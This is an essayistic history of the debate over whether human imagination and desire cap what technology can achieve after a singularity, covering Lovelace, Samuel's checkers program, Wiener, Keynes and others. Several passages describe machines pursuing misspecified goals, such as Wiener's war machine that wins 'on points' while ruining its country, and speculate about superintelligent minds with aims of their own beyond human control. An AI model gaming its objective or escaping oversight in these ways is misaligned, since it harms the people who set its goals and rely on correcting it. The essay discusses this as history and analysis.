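# Whether human imagination and desire limit what technology could achieve after a singularity

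## The claim and the distinctions needed to test it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word this sense in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected progress to be much faster after that point, partly because the new minds could create still more intelligent minds in less and less time. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. *Superintelligence* (Vallotton, 2025), an assessment for the Swiss defence department, defines it in nearly the same way, as intelligence that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all domains.

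Other people use "singularity" more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that he was wrong. The dispute over limits only becomes interesting once something more intelligent than people is doing the inventing, so it needs Vinge's stricter sense.

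Some people expect human imagination and desire to limit what technology achieves after a singularity. They argue that people can imagine only so much and go on wanting health, comfort, love and amusement much as they always have, so even an enormously powerful technology would end up serving familiar purposes. Others reply that technology's capabilities could exceed anything people can foresee or ask for.

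### The argument

Parts of the limiting view appear in recent remarks by people who run AI companies, usually one at a time. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote of the AI systems his industry is building that "we will be limited by good ideas". He also predicted that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, but he does not seem to believe that desires are fixed, because he expects people to find "new things to want".

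Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has come closer. In a November 2025 interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he predicted that "AI will actually saturate on anything humans can think of". His reason was that "there's a limit", and he gave the example of food, of which people can eat only so much. He repeated the idea at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that with enough robots "you won't be able to even think of something to ask the robot for". (The transcript has him saying that robots will "saturate all human", with the noun missing. Euronews (2026) heard "human needs".)

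Musk does not conclude that technology would stop there, though. In the November interview, he went on to say that AI and robots would do things for AI and robots once they had run out of ways to make humans happy. His ceiling therefore applies only to what machines do for people. Fortune (2026) also reported him saying that output would pass "what people possibly could think of as abundance", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that imagination sets the limit.

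In *The Future of Being Human*, the novelist Sylvia Engdahl starts from a more general premise, that a technology gets past the experimental stage "when, and only when, it serves human needs and/or desires". She therefore doubts that genetic and neurological technologies will open a wide gap between kinds of people.

No single author appears to have defended the whole chain of reasoning. Assembled from its parts, it runs like this:

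1. Technology does only what someone intends it to do.
2. People intend only what they can imagine and what they want.
3. Human imagination is finite, and human wants stay much the same.
4. So what technology achieves has a ceiling, and human beings set it.

This chain of reasoning implies two limits, and one could hold without the other. The *imagination limit* is the claim that technology can produce only what humans can imagine. The *desire limit* is the claim that technology will produce only what humans want, and that these wants will stay much the same.

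The argument has a gap because step 1 refers to "someone" and step 2 to "people". If a machine can have its own intentions, it counts as "someone", and the limits of human imagination and desire need not limit what it does. The argument therefore needs another premise, that humans remain the ones whose intentions count.

A finite imagination can also be extremely large. A person with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could form 10,000 to the power 20, or 10 to the power 80, different twenty-word strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion billion made sense, 10 to the power 62 would remain, far more than anyone could ever think through. "What humans are able to imagine" might therefore mean everything a person could in principle think of, which is finite but may be too vast to ever limit technology. Or it might mean the things people will actually think of in the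 time they have, which is a tiny sample. The imagination limit is much more plausible on the second reading, but then it is a limit of time and attention, which a faster thinker could ease.

The phrase "stay much the same" has a similar problem. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered Altman's list of family, games and lakes by noting that people in 1000 BCE already did all those things. Those pleasures stayed roughly constant over the next three thousand years, while what technology achieved changed enormously. Constant wants limit achievement only if they can be satisfied. The desire for food can be, but the desire to live longer or to understand the universe may not be. Musk's interviewer, the investor Nikhil Kamath, raised another want that is hard to satisfy. He suggested that people compete, so if everyone has enough, "enough is not enough".

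### What could happen and what does

*Capability* is what could be brought about if someone or something set out to do it. *Achievement* is what is in fact brought about, and it depends on aims as well as capability. A device that works in the laboratory but that nobody ever manufactures is part of its age's capability but hardly part of its achievement. Engdahl's premise concerns the step from capability to achievement, specifically which technologies spread, so a person could fully accept it and still believe that there is no human limit on what a laboratory could build.

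Someone who accepts the desire limit can agree that capability grows without any human ceiling and still expect achievement to level off, because people would leave most of that capability unused. The imagination limit is the stronger claim, because it puts some results out of reach even for people who would be glad to have them.

Whether that is true depends on what "imagine" means, since the word covers at least three abilities. People can *imagine* a result by having it in mind before it exists. They can *specify* it by stating a goal precisely enough to judge a result against it. They can *recognise* it by telling, once it exists, whether it meets the goal.

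People can sometimes specify a goal without being able to imagine the result beforehand or recognise it afterwards. For example, anyone can specify the task of finding the two large primes whose product is a given number several hundred digits long. Nobody has the answer in mind beforehand, but anyone with a computer can check it by multiplying the primes together. Altman mentions that people now wonder whether AI can produce a beautifully written novel. Readers may recognise one when they finish it, but no one has managed to write down the test that it passes. The goal for a container that must keep nuclear waste sealed for 10,000 years is clear, but nobody will be around to check the result.

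Step 2 of the argument does not make these distinctions. It could mean that people must picture a result before technology can deliver it, which the prime number example refutes. It could also mean only that people must be able to say what they are looking for. The example is consistent with this weaker claim, but the claim places a much higher limit on what technology could achieve.

### Who sets the aims

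How much either limit matters also depends on whose aims the technology serves. There are three cases to keep apart.

In one case, humans set the aims and machines carry them out. *Three Observations*, an essay that Altman published in February 2025, describes this case when it promises everyone "unlimited genius to direct however they can imagine". It also calls artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that handle complex problems at a human level in many fields) a lever on human willfulness. The limiting argument is strongest here, because the machines do only what someone thinks to request.

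In another, machines choose the aims but hold human values. Altman has something like this in mind when he describes solving the "alignment problem" as getting AI systems to act toward "what we collectively really want over the long-term", unlike social media feeds, which serve short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. A machine of this kind could think of a project that no human had ever thought of and pursue it because humans would value the result. Human imagination would then no longer limit what technology could achieve. Human desire might still limit it, depending on how broadly "really want" is understood. If people can really want something they have never thought of, human values may be a very loose constraint.

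Musk's own remarks at Davos hint at this possibility. He wondered which questions people do not know to ask and said that AI would help with them. If AI suggests those questions, it supplies some of the imagination.

In the remaining case, machines have aims of their own that are not human ones. Vinge thought this the natural result of building a mind far above the human level: it would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. Musk's robots working for robots belong here too. Limits would remain, from physics and from whatever the machines themselves could conceive of and care about, but human beings would not be the ones setting them. (Vinge's view that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable to humans is a separate claim. Machines could do things that people never wanted and yet understood perfectly well.)

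These cases are not always easy to separate. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, expects machine intelligence to pass human intelligence and to merge with it through tiny robots in the body and brain. If that happened, it would be unclear whose imagination counts as human. Someone who says that human imagination sets the limit, but also expects that imagination to grow a thousandfold, has said little about where the limit lies.

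### A million designs

An example with made-up numbers shows how these distinctions work together. Suppose engineers want a coating that stops ice from forming on aircraft wings. There are 1,000,000 possible recipes and 1 in 100,000 works, so 10 recipes would do the job, but nobody knows which ones.

Suppose the engineers list 1,000 different recipes at random, each with a 99.999% chance of being useless. The chance that all 1,000 are useless is about 0.99999^1000, or 0.99, so there is roughly a 1% chance that the list contains at least one suitable recipe. They would have to list about 67,000 recipes to have an even chance.

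If a machine tests all 1,000,000 recipes by checking whether ice forms on each coating under these conditions, it should find about 10 that work. The engineers pictured none of those recipes in advance. They only needed to want a result and have a way to test for it.

Engineers would not guess at random. If their training made each guess a hundred times more likely to succeed than chance, a list of 1,000 would succeed about 63% of the time. But expertise can also hurt. If everyone's guesses cluster around familiar recipes and the 10 good ones lie elsewhere, the chance of success is zero. The full search gives the same result in both cases because it does not depend on what people find natural to think of.

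A full search is only practical if trials are quick. At one hour per trial, a single test rig would need about 114 years to get through the million, and a thousand rigs would need about six weeks. Vinge emphasised speed. He compared natural selection, which tests variations in the world itself and only as fast as organisms live and die, with humans, who can run what-ifs in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to make a further jump of that kind. Natural selection also shows that a search can find working designs without anyone having imagined them or specified a goal.

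Suppose next that nobody can run the test, perhaps because the coating has to last two hundred years and no one knows how to simulate that. The machine can still manufacture all 1,000,000 coatings, including the 10 good ones, but anyone who picks one at random has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a good one.

A rough substitute test can still leave mostly bad coatings. Suppose it passes every good coating and wrongly passes just 1 in 1,000 of the bad ones. About 1,000 bad coatings then pass along with the 10 good ones, so a coating that has passed is still 99% likely to be bad. In this version, people are limited by their ability to recognize good coatings, and a longer list of ideas would not help them. A superintelligence might be able to tell which coatings are good, but the people using them would have to trust its judgment.

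Finally, suppose the test works but nobody wants an ice-proof coating, perhaps because nobody flies. No one runs the search, so no suitable coatings are found, even though the 10 recipes are as possible as before. Here only the desire limit applies, and it lasts only as long as no one with access to the machine wants the coating. A machine with its own uses for the coating would run the search anyway.

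In an intermediate case, people do not want the coating because it has never occurred to them that wings could stay free of ice. They might want it as soon as they saw it. It is hard to say whether their wants would then have changed or whether they would only have learned what would satisfy a want they already had, and much of the disagreement about fixed desires depends on the answer.

### The premises in dispute

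With the ambiguities removed, the argument for a human ceiling depends on several premises, any of which could fail without the others:

- A machine does nothing beyond what someone intends.
- The aims that count remain human aims.
- People cannot get from technology what they are unable to imagine, or at least to specify and recognise.
- Human wants stay much the same.
- Wants that stay the same hold achievement in place, even while capability grows.

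The oldest quarrel is over the premise about machines and intentions, and it began with a machine that nobody had finished building.

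## Whether a machine can do more than it is told, 1843 to 1960

The Analytical Engine was a general-purpose mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but never finished. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a French article about it and added her own long *Notes by the Translator*, in which she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote in Note G, the last of the notes, that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it could follow a piece of mathematical analysis but had no power to anticipate new truths.

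Lovelace's condition is the earliest form of the imagination limit. If a machine does only what people know how to order it to do, somebody has to have the idea first. The condition is stricter than the imagination limit in one respect, because people must also know how to turn the idea into orders. People imagined flying machines long before anyone knew how to give instructions for making one.

But a lot depends on what counts as knowing how to order something. Note G also contains a step-by-step plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Someone with that plan knows how to order the next number without knowing what it is. The engineers in the earlier example, who had a machine test a million coatings, were in the same position.

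In Note A, Lovelace supposed that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use. She also expected that rearranging formulas for the engine would throw many subjects "into new lights" for the people doing it. Her text therefore supports a limit on a machine's initiative better than it supports a limit on its results. She was also writing about one engine, and made no forecast about technology in general.

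### Turing's replies

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, named "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and answered several versions of it. One version was that a machine never does anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not just grown from a seed planted by teaching. He answered another version, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by saying that machines surprised him very often.

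Turing admitted that machines surprised him largely because he worked out what to expect from them in a hurry and made mistakes. By itself, his surprise is a weak reply to the claim that machines can only do what they are told, since a shopper who adds up badly can be surprised by a till that has done nothing original.

Turing's better reply was that people expect no surprises from machines because they assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the fact's consequences. This assumption is often useful, but it is false.

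Checkers shows that people can know the rules of a game without knowing everything that follows from them. The rules fit on a page, but Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that a complete exploration of the game would involve about 10 to the power 40 choices of moves, which would take a machine 10 to the power 21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. In 1950, everyone who knew the rules had, in principle, all the information needed to work out whether the first player could force a win, but nobody knew the answer.

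### A program that outplayed its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wanted computers to learn from experience so that people would not have to spell out every detail of how to solve a problem. He demonstrated a learning checkers program on television in February 1956.

The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It listed its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those, usually at least three moves deep and as many as twenty when captures were in prospect. It could rarely see to the end of the game, so it needed a way to judge the boards where it stopped. Samuel gave it a formula of this kind:

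score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measures the machine's advantage over its opponent on one feature of the board, such as how freely its pieces can move. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts and whether it counts for or against.

The program then worked backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Suppose one move could lead to a score of +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and another could lead to +2 or +1. The program would choose the second, because it guarantees at least +1.

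Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In the simpler one, it stored board positions with their scores. If a three-move look-ahead ended at a stored position, that position's score already accounted for three further moves, so the program effectively looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played like a rather better-than-average novice.

The other method, which matters more for the dispute, changed the weights. After each move, the program compared the score its formula had given an earlier board with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the formula had given +4 and looking ahead gave +10, the formula had undervalued the earlier board. The features that had counted in the machine's favour then needed more weight, and those that had counted against it needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these errors and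 set the weights from that record. From time to time, it also replaced the least useful features with others from a reserve list.

To get enough practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula during a game, while Beta kept the same one. When Alpha did better, Beta took over Alpha's formula, so the opposition also improved. When Alpha kept losing, the program cut the weight of the leading feature in Alpha's formula to zero, a crude way to make Alpha try a different approach.

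Samuel had not given the program the correct weights, or even told it which features were good to have. In one series of tests, the program found after 13 or 14 games that many of the weights' initial signs were wrong. He reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program.

After 28 games, the version of Samuel's checkers program that adjusted its weights still had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that the improved program still could not outplay checkers masters. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* recalls the program's famous game against Robert Nealey and says Samuel's work gave people the false impression that checkers was "solved". The program shows that a machine can play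 better than its author, but not that a machine of that period could play better than the best humans.

There was also a small imagination limit inside it. The program chose its features from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up, and he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. If something important about checkers never made it onto the list, the program could not take it into account. (Samuel had come across some of the features more or less by accident, so even the list was not entirely a product of his foresight.)

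Samuel also fixed the program's aim by deciding that having more pieces than the opponent was good, and the program could not change that. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He saw the checkers program as evidence that machines could escape the full control of their makers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their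 designers".

Wiener's argument was largely about time. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build. But understanding it could take years, and the machine acts quickly, so people may not know to switch it off until it is too late. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

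Wiener also recalled "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A war machine could go wrong in a similar way. Nobody could train one on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He concluded that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

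A machine with no aims of its own can still bring about things that no human desires, which is a problem for the idea that human desire limits what technology could achieve. Nobody wanted a warehouse full of unsold bottles, but the factory produced them because its owner had asked for something slightly different from what he wanted.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and newspapers took notice. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 page headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

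Arthur L. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (*Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). In his view, a machine's apparent conclusions were only the logical consequences of its program and data. Its apparent intentions were those of the programmer, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer had specified. Samuel accepted that one machine might design a more capable one, but insisted that it could not do so until someone had instructed it how to proceed.

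Samuel did not dispute that his own program could beat him, but he denied that it had any purposes except the ones he had given it.

### Following from instructions and being foreseen

A result can follow from a machine's instructions and data even if whoever gave the instructions did not foresee it. Recognizing this removes much of the disagreement.

The final weights in the checkers program had the first property but not the second. Anyone who ran the program again with the same starting weights and the same moves from its opponents would get the same final weights. But Samuel did not know those weights in advance. If he had, he could have typed them in and skipped several hours of training.

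A result can also be foreseen even though the program does not specify it. For example, an engineer who knows that a part overheats may correctly predict that the computer will print nonsense this afternoon. Samuel makes an exception to his rule for malfunctions.

So "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that the output follows from the program and the data. But the imagination limit depends on reading it to mean that someone already had the output in mind, which is false. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) warns against two related mistakes: thinking that a computer can behave no more intelligently than its programmer, and thinking that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do. Samuel's program is a counterexample to the first, at least in checkers.

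The data weaken the saying further. When the program played against people, its weights depended partly on their moves, which Samuel had not chosen. The opponents had put something into the program, but they did not intend to design a checkers player.

Later machines have surprised experts who play far better than Samuel did, but one case is enough to show that a machine can do more than it is told, and Samuel had provided one by 1959.

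Samuel had a stronger case about the will. His program's aim came from him, through the sign of a single term, and Wiener's examples do not require a machine to want anything. The factory does what its owner asked. Wiener sometimes went further, comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters and arguing that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. The checkers program is poor evidence for that, because it got better at checkers without becoming less obedient.

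But Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" support most of Wiener's argument. A programmer can choose the main goal and the rules for deriving smaller goals from it without foreseeing which smaller goals will emerge. In a small example from Samuel's 1959 paper, his program adjusted its scoring formula to make earlier scores agree with later ones. A formula that only counted the squares on the board would make the scores agree perfectly, since the number of squares never changes, but it would be useless for choosing a move. Samuel noticed the problem and relied on the fixed piece-advantage term to prevent it. Wiener worried about designers who would not notice such problems in time.

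Samuel ended by writing that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He left out a third position, which many philosophers hold, that people have a will and that it works through ordinary physical causes. If they are right, we cannot conclude that a machine has no will just because its behaviour follows from its construction and inputs. Any particular machine may still lack one, and nothing about the checkers program suggests that it had one.

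Samuel and Wiener probably disagreed less than they seemed to. In comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". But he quoted with approval Wiener's earlier view that the danger from machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will. A factory owner asking for the wrong thing is a fair example of such a shortcoming.

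### The modern version of Lovelace's view

Some writers still defend Lovelace's position almost word for word. *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, takes its first heading from her sentence about what people know how to order a machine to do. It argues that a computer is valuable because it cannot think and because it preserves human thoughts in a form it can execute.

Lovelace said that one engine could not originate anything, and the physicist Robert Logan and the communication scholar Adriana Braga try to explain why no computer could. In *The Singularity Hoax*, Braga and Logan (2021) argue that computers will never be more intelligent than people, because human intelligence involves much more than logic and computation. They say that advocates of the singularity ignore, among other things, imagination, desires, purpose, curiosity, values and humour, all of which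 they describe as unique to humans. In a heading in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) conclude that AI systems have no goals or feelings "and hence cannot act".

This is an argument that the singularity will not happen, and it sets no limit on technology after one. But if they are right, humans will keep supplying all the ideas and aims, which is a premise of the argument that human imagination and desire limit technology.

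To reach that conclusion, they would have to show that the things on their list are necessary for producing new results, not just characteristic of human intelligence. The checkers program counts against this, because it had no curiosity or sense of humour and still found a better way to play than its author knew.

Braga and Logan would also have to show that no machine could ever have these characteristics, which is much harder than showing that the machines of 2017 or 2021 lacked them. Calling them unique to humans does not help, because a hungry dog has desires and a kitten with a cardboard box is plainly curious. If evolution could produce such traits in several kinds of animal, what would stop engineers from producing them in a machine? They might answer that a machine could only imitate desire, without feeling it. They would then need to explain why the missing feeling limits what the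 machine can make. Samuel's piece-advantage term was not a felt wish to win, but it still steered the program towards winning.

The publisher's description of *AI and the Singularity*, a collection that Logan and Braga edited, is more cautious than either paper. It says that the contributors range from advocates to sceptics and that no conclusion can yet be reached.

Desire is still the best part of their case, because machines like Samuel's do need someone to supply an aim.

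## Whether technology serves fixed human desires, from the 1920s to the 1960s

If people have to supply a machine's aims, it matters whether those aims change. British writers were arguing about this in the 1920s, before computers existed.

### Haldane and Russell

The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1924) argued in *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* that science changes what people find acceptable. He first made the case in a lecture at Cambridge in February 1923. His main evidence was what he called biological inventions, which create a new relationship between people and other living things, or among people. He wrote that such an invention tends to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual".

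One of Haldane's examples was milking. Someone who had never heard of it would be disgusted to learn that people drink a cow's secretions and let some of them rot into cheese. By 1923 milking seemed so natural that only the idea of doing it electrically was slightly disgusting. Haldane thought moral rules changed in the same way. Once people understood hygiene, resignation to an epidemic stopped being a religious virtue and became an offence. He concluded that "no beliefs, no values, no institutions are safe".

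Haldane's boldest forecast was that children would be grown outside the human body. He presented it as a student essay on the history of biology, written 150 years later. In the essay, scientists produce the first such child in 1951, the Pope and the Caliph condemn the practice in 1960, and eventually women give birth to fewer than 30% of British children. Nobody has yet brought a human pregnancy to term outside the womb, but Haldane was roughly right about how people would react to a milder invention, in vitro fertilisation. It led to its first birth in 1978. Many people were outraged, but it is now ordinary medicine in much of the world.

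But people can come to accept new things without developing new desires. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation want a child, as couples did long before the technique existed. Haldane's cases show that present disgust poorly predicts what people will later do with technology, but they don't show whether people's underlying desires have changed.

In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) argued that science had mostly not changed human desires. He wrote that science can help people satisfy the passions they already have, or it can change their picture of the world. He set the second effect almost wholly aside because he judged that the first had mattered far more. In his account, people had used the extra productivity that science gave them to satisfy existing desires, first by increasing the population, then by living more comfortably, and then by fighting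 bigger wars.

He also expected science to serve the purposes of whoever held power, and he thought those purposes mainly evil. If he was right, the desires that steer technology belong to a few rulers and industrialists rather than to humanity in general.

He thought rivalry was one of the strongest of those wants. Two football teams could score many more goals if they took turns kicking the ball into each net, but nobody proposes this, because the object is to win. A desire to win can stay the same for centuries without anyone ever satisfying it.

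Russell expected physiologists to find ways of controlling emotions, perhaps by injection. He imagined a secret society of physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with benevolence. But he thought the physiologists would have to be benevolent already, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting soldiers with ferocity.

That is a better argument for lasting desires than a general appeal to human nature, because it still works after someone invents a drug that changes desires. Whoever has the drug will decide how to use it based on their current desires. However, the argument only covers changes that people make on purpose.

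### Bernal's two futures

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal paid more attention to changes that nobody intends. He contrasted a "future of desire", which people hope for, with a "future of fate", which will happen regardless. He thought human desires were becoming the chief agent of change in the universe, but rarely brought about the change people wanted. Wiener later made the same point on a small scale with his example of a bottle factory.

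Bernal imagined people moving into space and replacing most of their bodies with machinery. He predicted that they would take the physical steps without considering the psychological consequences. This partly answers Russell, because someone might give up a failing body to stay alive and then find that their appetites had changed in ways no one had chosen.

He also wrote more generally of the future people seek that "in achieving it we become different; becoming different we desire something new". If that always happened, any limit set by human desire would rise each time people reached it.

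Bernal was not sure that humanity would keep developing. He took seriously the idea, then fashionable among followers of Freud, that scientific and artistic work is an outlet for more primitive desires that people cannot satisfy. A sounder psychology might let people satisfy those desires directly. Humanity could then settle into a permanent golden age of eating, love-making, dancing and singing, and stop developing. He wrote that the outcome would probably depend more on people's desires than on their capacities. This is very close to the view that human desire limits what technology could achieve, although Bernal offered it as one possibility and hoped for another.

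Bernal's other possibility required only a minority to stay restless. He pictured scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, transforming themselves and leaving for space. Everyone else would live happily on Earth, possibly in a human zoo so well managed that they never noticed it. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that contentment stops technology only if nearly everyone able to develop it is content, or if the contented people can stop the others.

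Bernal had no measurements to support any of this. In a 1968 foreword to a later edition, he still called the section on psychology the most important in the book, but he found it too Freudian (Bernal, 1970).

### Keynes's hundred-year forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them brings a sense of superiority. He forecast that people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would prefer to devote further energy to non-economic purposes. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

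Keynes predicted that within a century people in "progressive countries" would live four to eight times as well as they did in 1930. That takes growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He suggested that people could then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, largely because most of them would be unhappy with nothing to do.

Keynes's forecast of living standards has held up well, even though he assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population, and both occurred. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British output per person in 2011 was a little over 5 times its 1931 level. The economics website Econlib puts the American figure for 2022 at 7.3 times the 1930 level, and the think tank Avenir Suisse puts Swiss income per person at about six times.

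Working hours have fallen far less than forecast. The predicted fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. By the figures Crafts uses, British men averaged about 2,500 hours in 1931 and still worked about 1,840 in 2011.

The change looks different when measured over a lifetime, though. A British man aged 20 in 1931 could expect 169,152 waking hours outside paid work over the rest of his life. A man of the same age in 2011 could expect 267,959, or 58% more. More than two-thirds of the increase falls in retirement, which has become much longer, mainly because people live longer. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have predicted a smaller rise, but the estimate depends on what Keynes would have assumed about life expectancy, and he never said. Some of the extra time goes to housework, which men do more of than they used to.

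Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, doubts that Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week as a firm prediction for 2030, because Keynes wrote that people would need some work to be contented "for many ages to come".

According to WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025), average working time worldwide fell from about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 to about 2,100 in 2025. People took roughly 35–40% of the rise in productivity as leisure and the rest as extra production. If their wants had been satisfied, they would have taken far more of it as leisure.

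Bibow thinks that relative needs help to keep people working. Crafts notes that other economists point to advertising, new goods that create new wants, and higher wages, which increase the income people lose by taking an hour off. People also cannot always choose their hours, and trade unions and working-class parties played a critical role in shortening them, according to WID.world. Working hours are therefore weak evidence about desire, and economists have since looked for more direct evidence of whether people reach a point where they have enough.

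Even absolute needs may be harder to satisfy than Keynes hoped. A person with pneumonia wants to recover regardless of what the neighbours have, so the need is absolute in Keynes's sense. People had long wanted to recover from pneumonia, but in 1930 no doctor could prescribe an antibiotic for it, and there was little anyone could buy that would help until the technology existed. As long as medicine keeps finding ways to treat people, they can put more and more effort into satisfying the same desire.

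Relative needs are harder to reconcile with the desire limit. Suppose everyone wants 10% more than the average person has, and technology lets them all get it within a year. The average then rises by 10%, so they all want another 10%. After 25 years of this, output is nearly 11 times what it was, though each person still wants just 10% more than the average.

Unchanging rivalry could lead people to make more without making anything new, if all that extra output were larger houses, for example. But Russell's main example of rivalry was war, and he observed that scientists who work for it "invent continually more elaborate methods of attack and defence".

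### Clarke on failed forecasts

Even if human desires do not limit technology, imagination might. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke attributed experts' frequent dismissal of things that soon happened to two kinds of failure. In a *failure of nerve*, the expert has the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. In a *failure of imagination*, the expert does not allow for the possibility of a decisive fact that nobody has yet discovered.

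One of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve was a 1926 argument by the chemist A. W. Bickerton that nobody could shoot a rocket to the Moon. Lifting one gram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 15,000 calories, and a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500, so Bickerton argued that the explosive could not lift even itself, let alone a passenger. But the fuel does not have to make the journey, because a rocket burns most of it early on, and many grams of fuel can push one gram of cargo. A Soviet probe hit the Moon in 1959.

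Clarke gave as an example of a failure of imagination the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. By the 1860s astronomers were working this out from the lines in the spectrum of starlight. Haldane made a similar mistake in *Daedalus*, where he doubted, on thermodynamic grounds, that "induced radio-activity" had commercial possibilities. Physicists discovered nuclear fission fifteen years after his lecture, and power stations were selling electricity from it in the 1950s.

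The rockets and power stations were built even though experts had failed to foresee them. People who believe that imagination limits technology might cite these failures as support, but the failures only show that the forecasters' own imagination was limited.

These examples do not refute the imagination limit either. Bickerton was attacking an idea that other people already had, and those people may have been essential to what followed. All three men also understood the goals of reaching the Moon, analysing a star or selling nuclear energy. They could not see how anyone would achieve them.

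X-rays are a better counterexample, and Clarke listed them among discoveries that nobody had expected. Wilhelm Röntgen came across them in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges in glass tubes, and within months doctors were using them to look at broken bones. Doctors had always wanted to know where a bone was broken, but they had not been asking for invisible rays that would photograph a living patient's skeleton. They could recognise the rays' use without having imagined them beforehand.

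Failed forecasts do not show that everything experts call impossible will eventually happen. A collection of them leaves out the sceptics who were right, such as those who said that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine, and it can also leave out the optimists who were wrong. Haldane was too cautious about nuclear power and too hopeful about artificial wombs in the same short book.

Bernal had accepted this limit on his own forecasts in 1929. He tried to work out the consequences of existing knowledge and admitted that he could not include "unimagined discovery", although one such discovery might redirect all of development.

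### Lem and Watts on getting any wish

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem asked what a civilisation would do if it could do almost anything that the laws of nature allow. For most of history, people's goals came from the need to survive hunger, disease and weather. Greater power over nature removes those pressures and leaves a civilisation to choose its own goals, and knowing how to do something does not settle whether to do it.

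Lem's definition of technology allowed for goals that no one had in mind at the start. He also thought it extremely unlikely that people would one day agree to keep everything as it was and stop inventing. The civilisation he described still has many options but too few reasons to choose among them.

He described a machine that could make the choice seem unnecessary. It would feed a person's senses an artificial world they could not tell from the real one, a technique he called phantomatics. People could then have any experience they could ask for, while the world outside the machine stayed as it was.

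Alan Watts, an English-born writer on Zen Buddhism, told a story about someone in nearly that position. In *Singularities Happen*, Swayne (2011) quotes a version from a piece called "Cosmic Drama", which he dates only to "decades ago". Watts died in 1973, so it belongs to this period or just after it.

In Watts's story, a person can dream anything they like each night, including a thousand years of life before morning. They begin with every pleasure they can imagine. After perhaps a month they want some adventure, and eventually they choose to forget that they are dreaming. Watts then applied the story to technology, which he said aimed at a push-button universe that would satisfy any desire. Someone with Aladdin's lamp would one day tell the jinni, "I would like a surprise." The control panel would need a SURPRISE button, with a time limit in case things became too dangerous.

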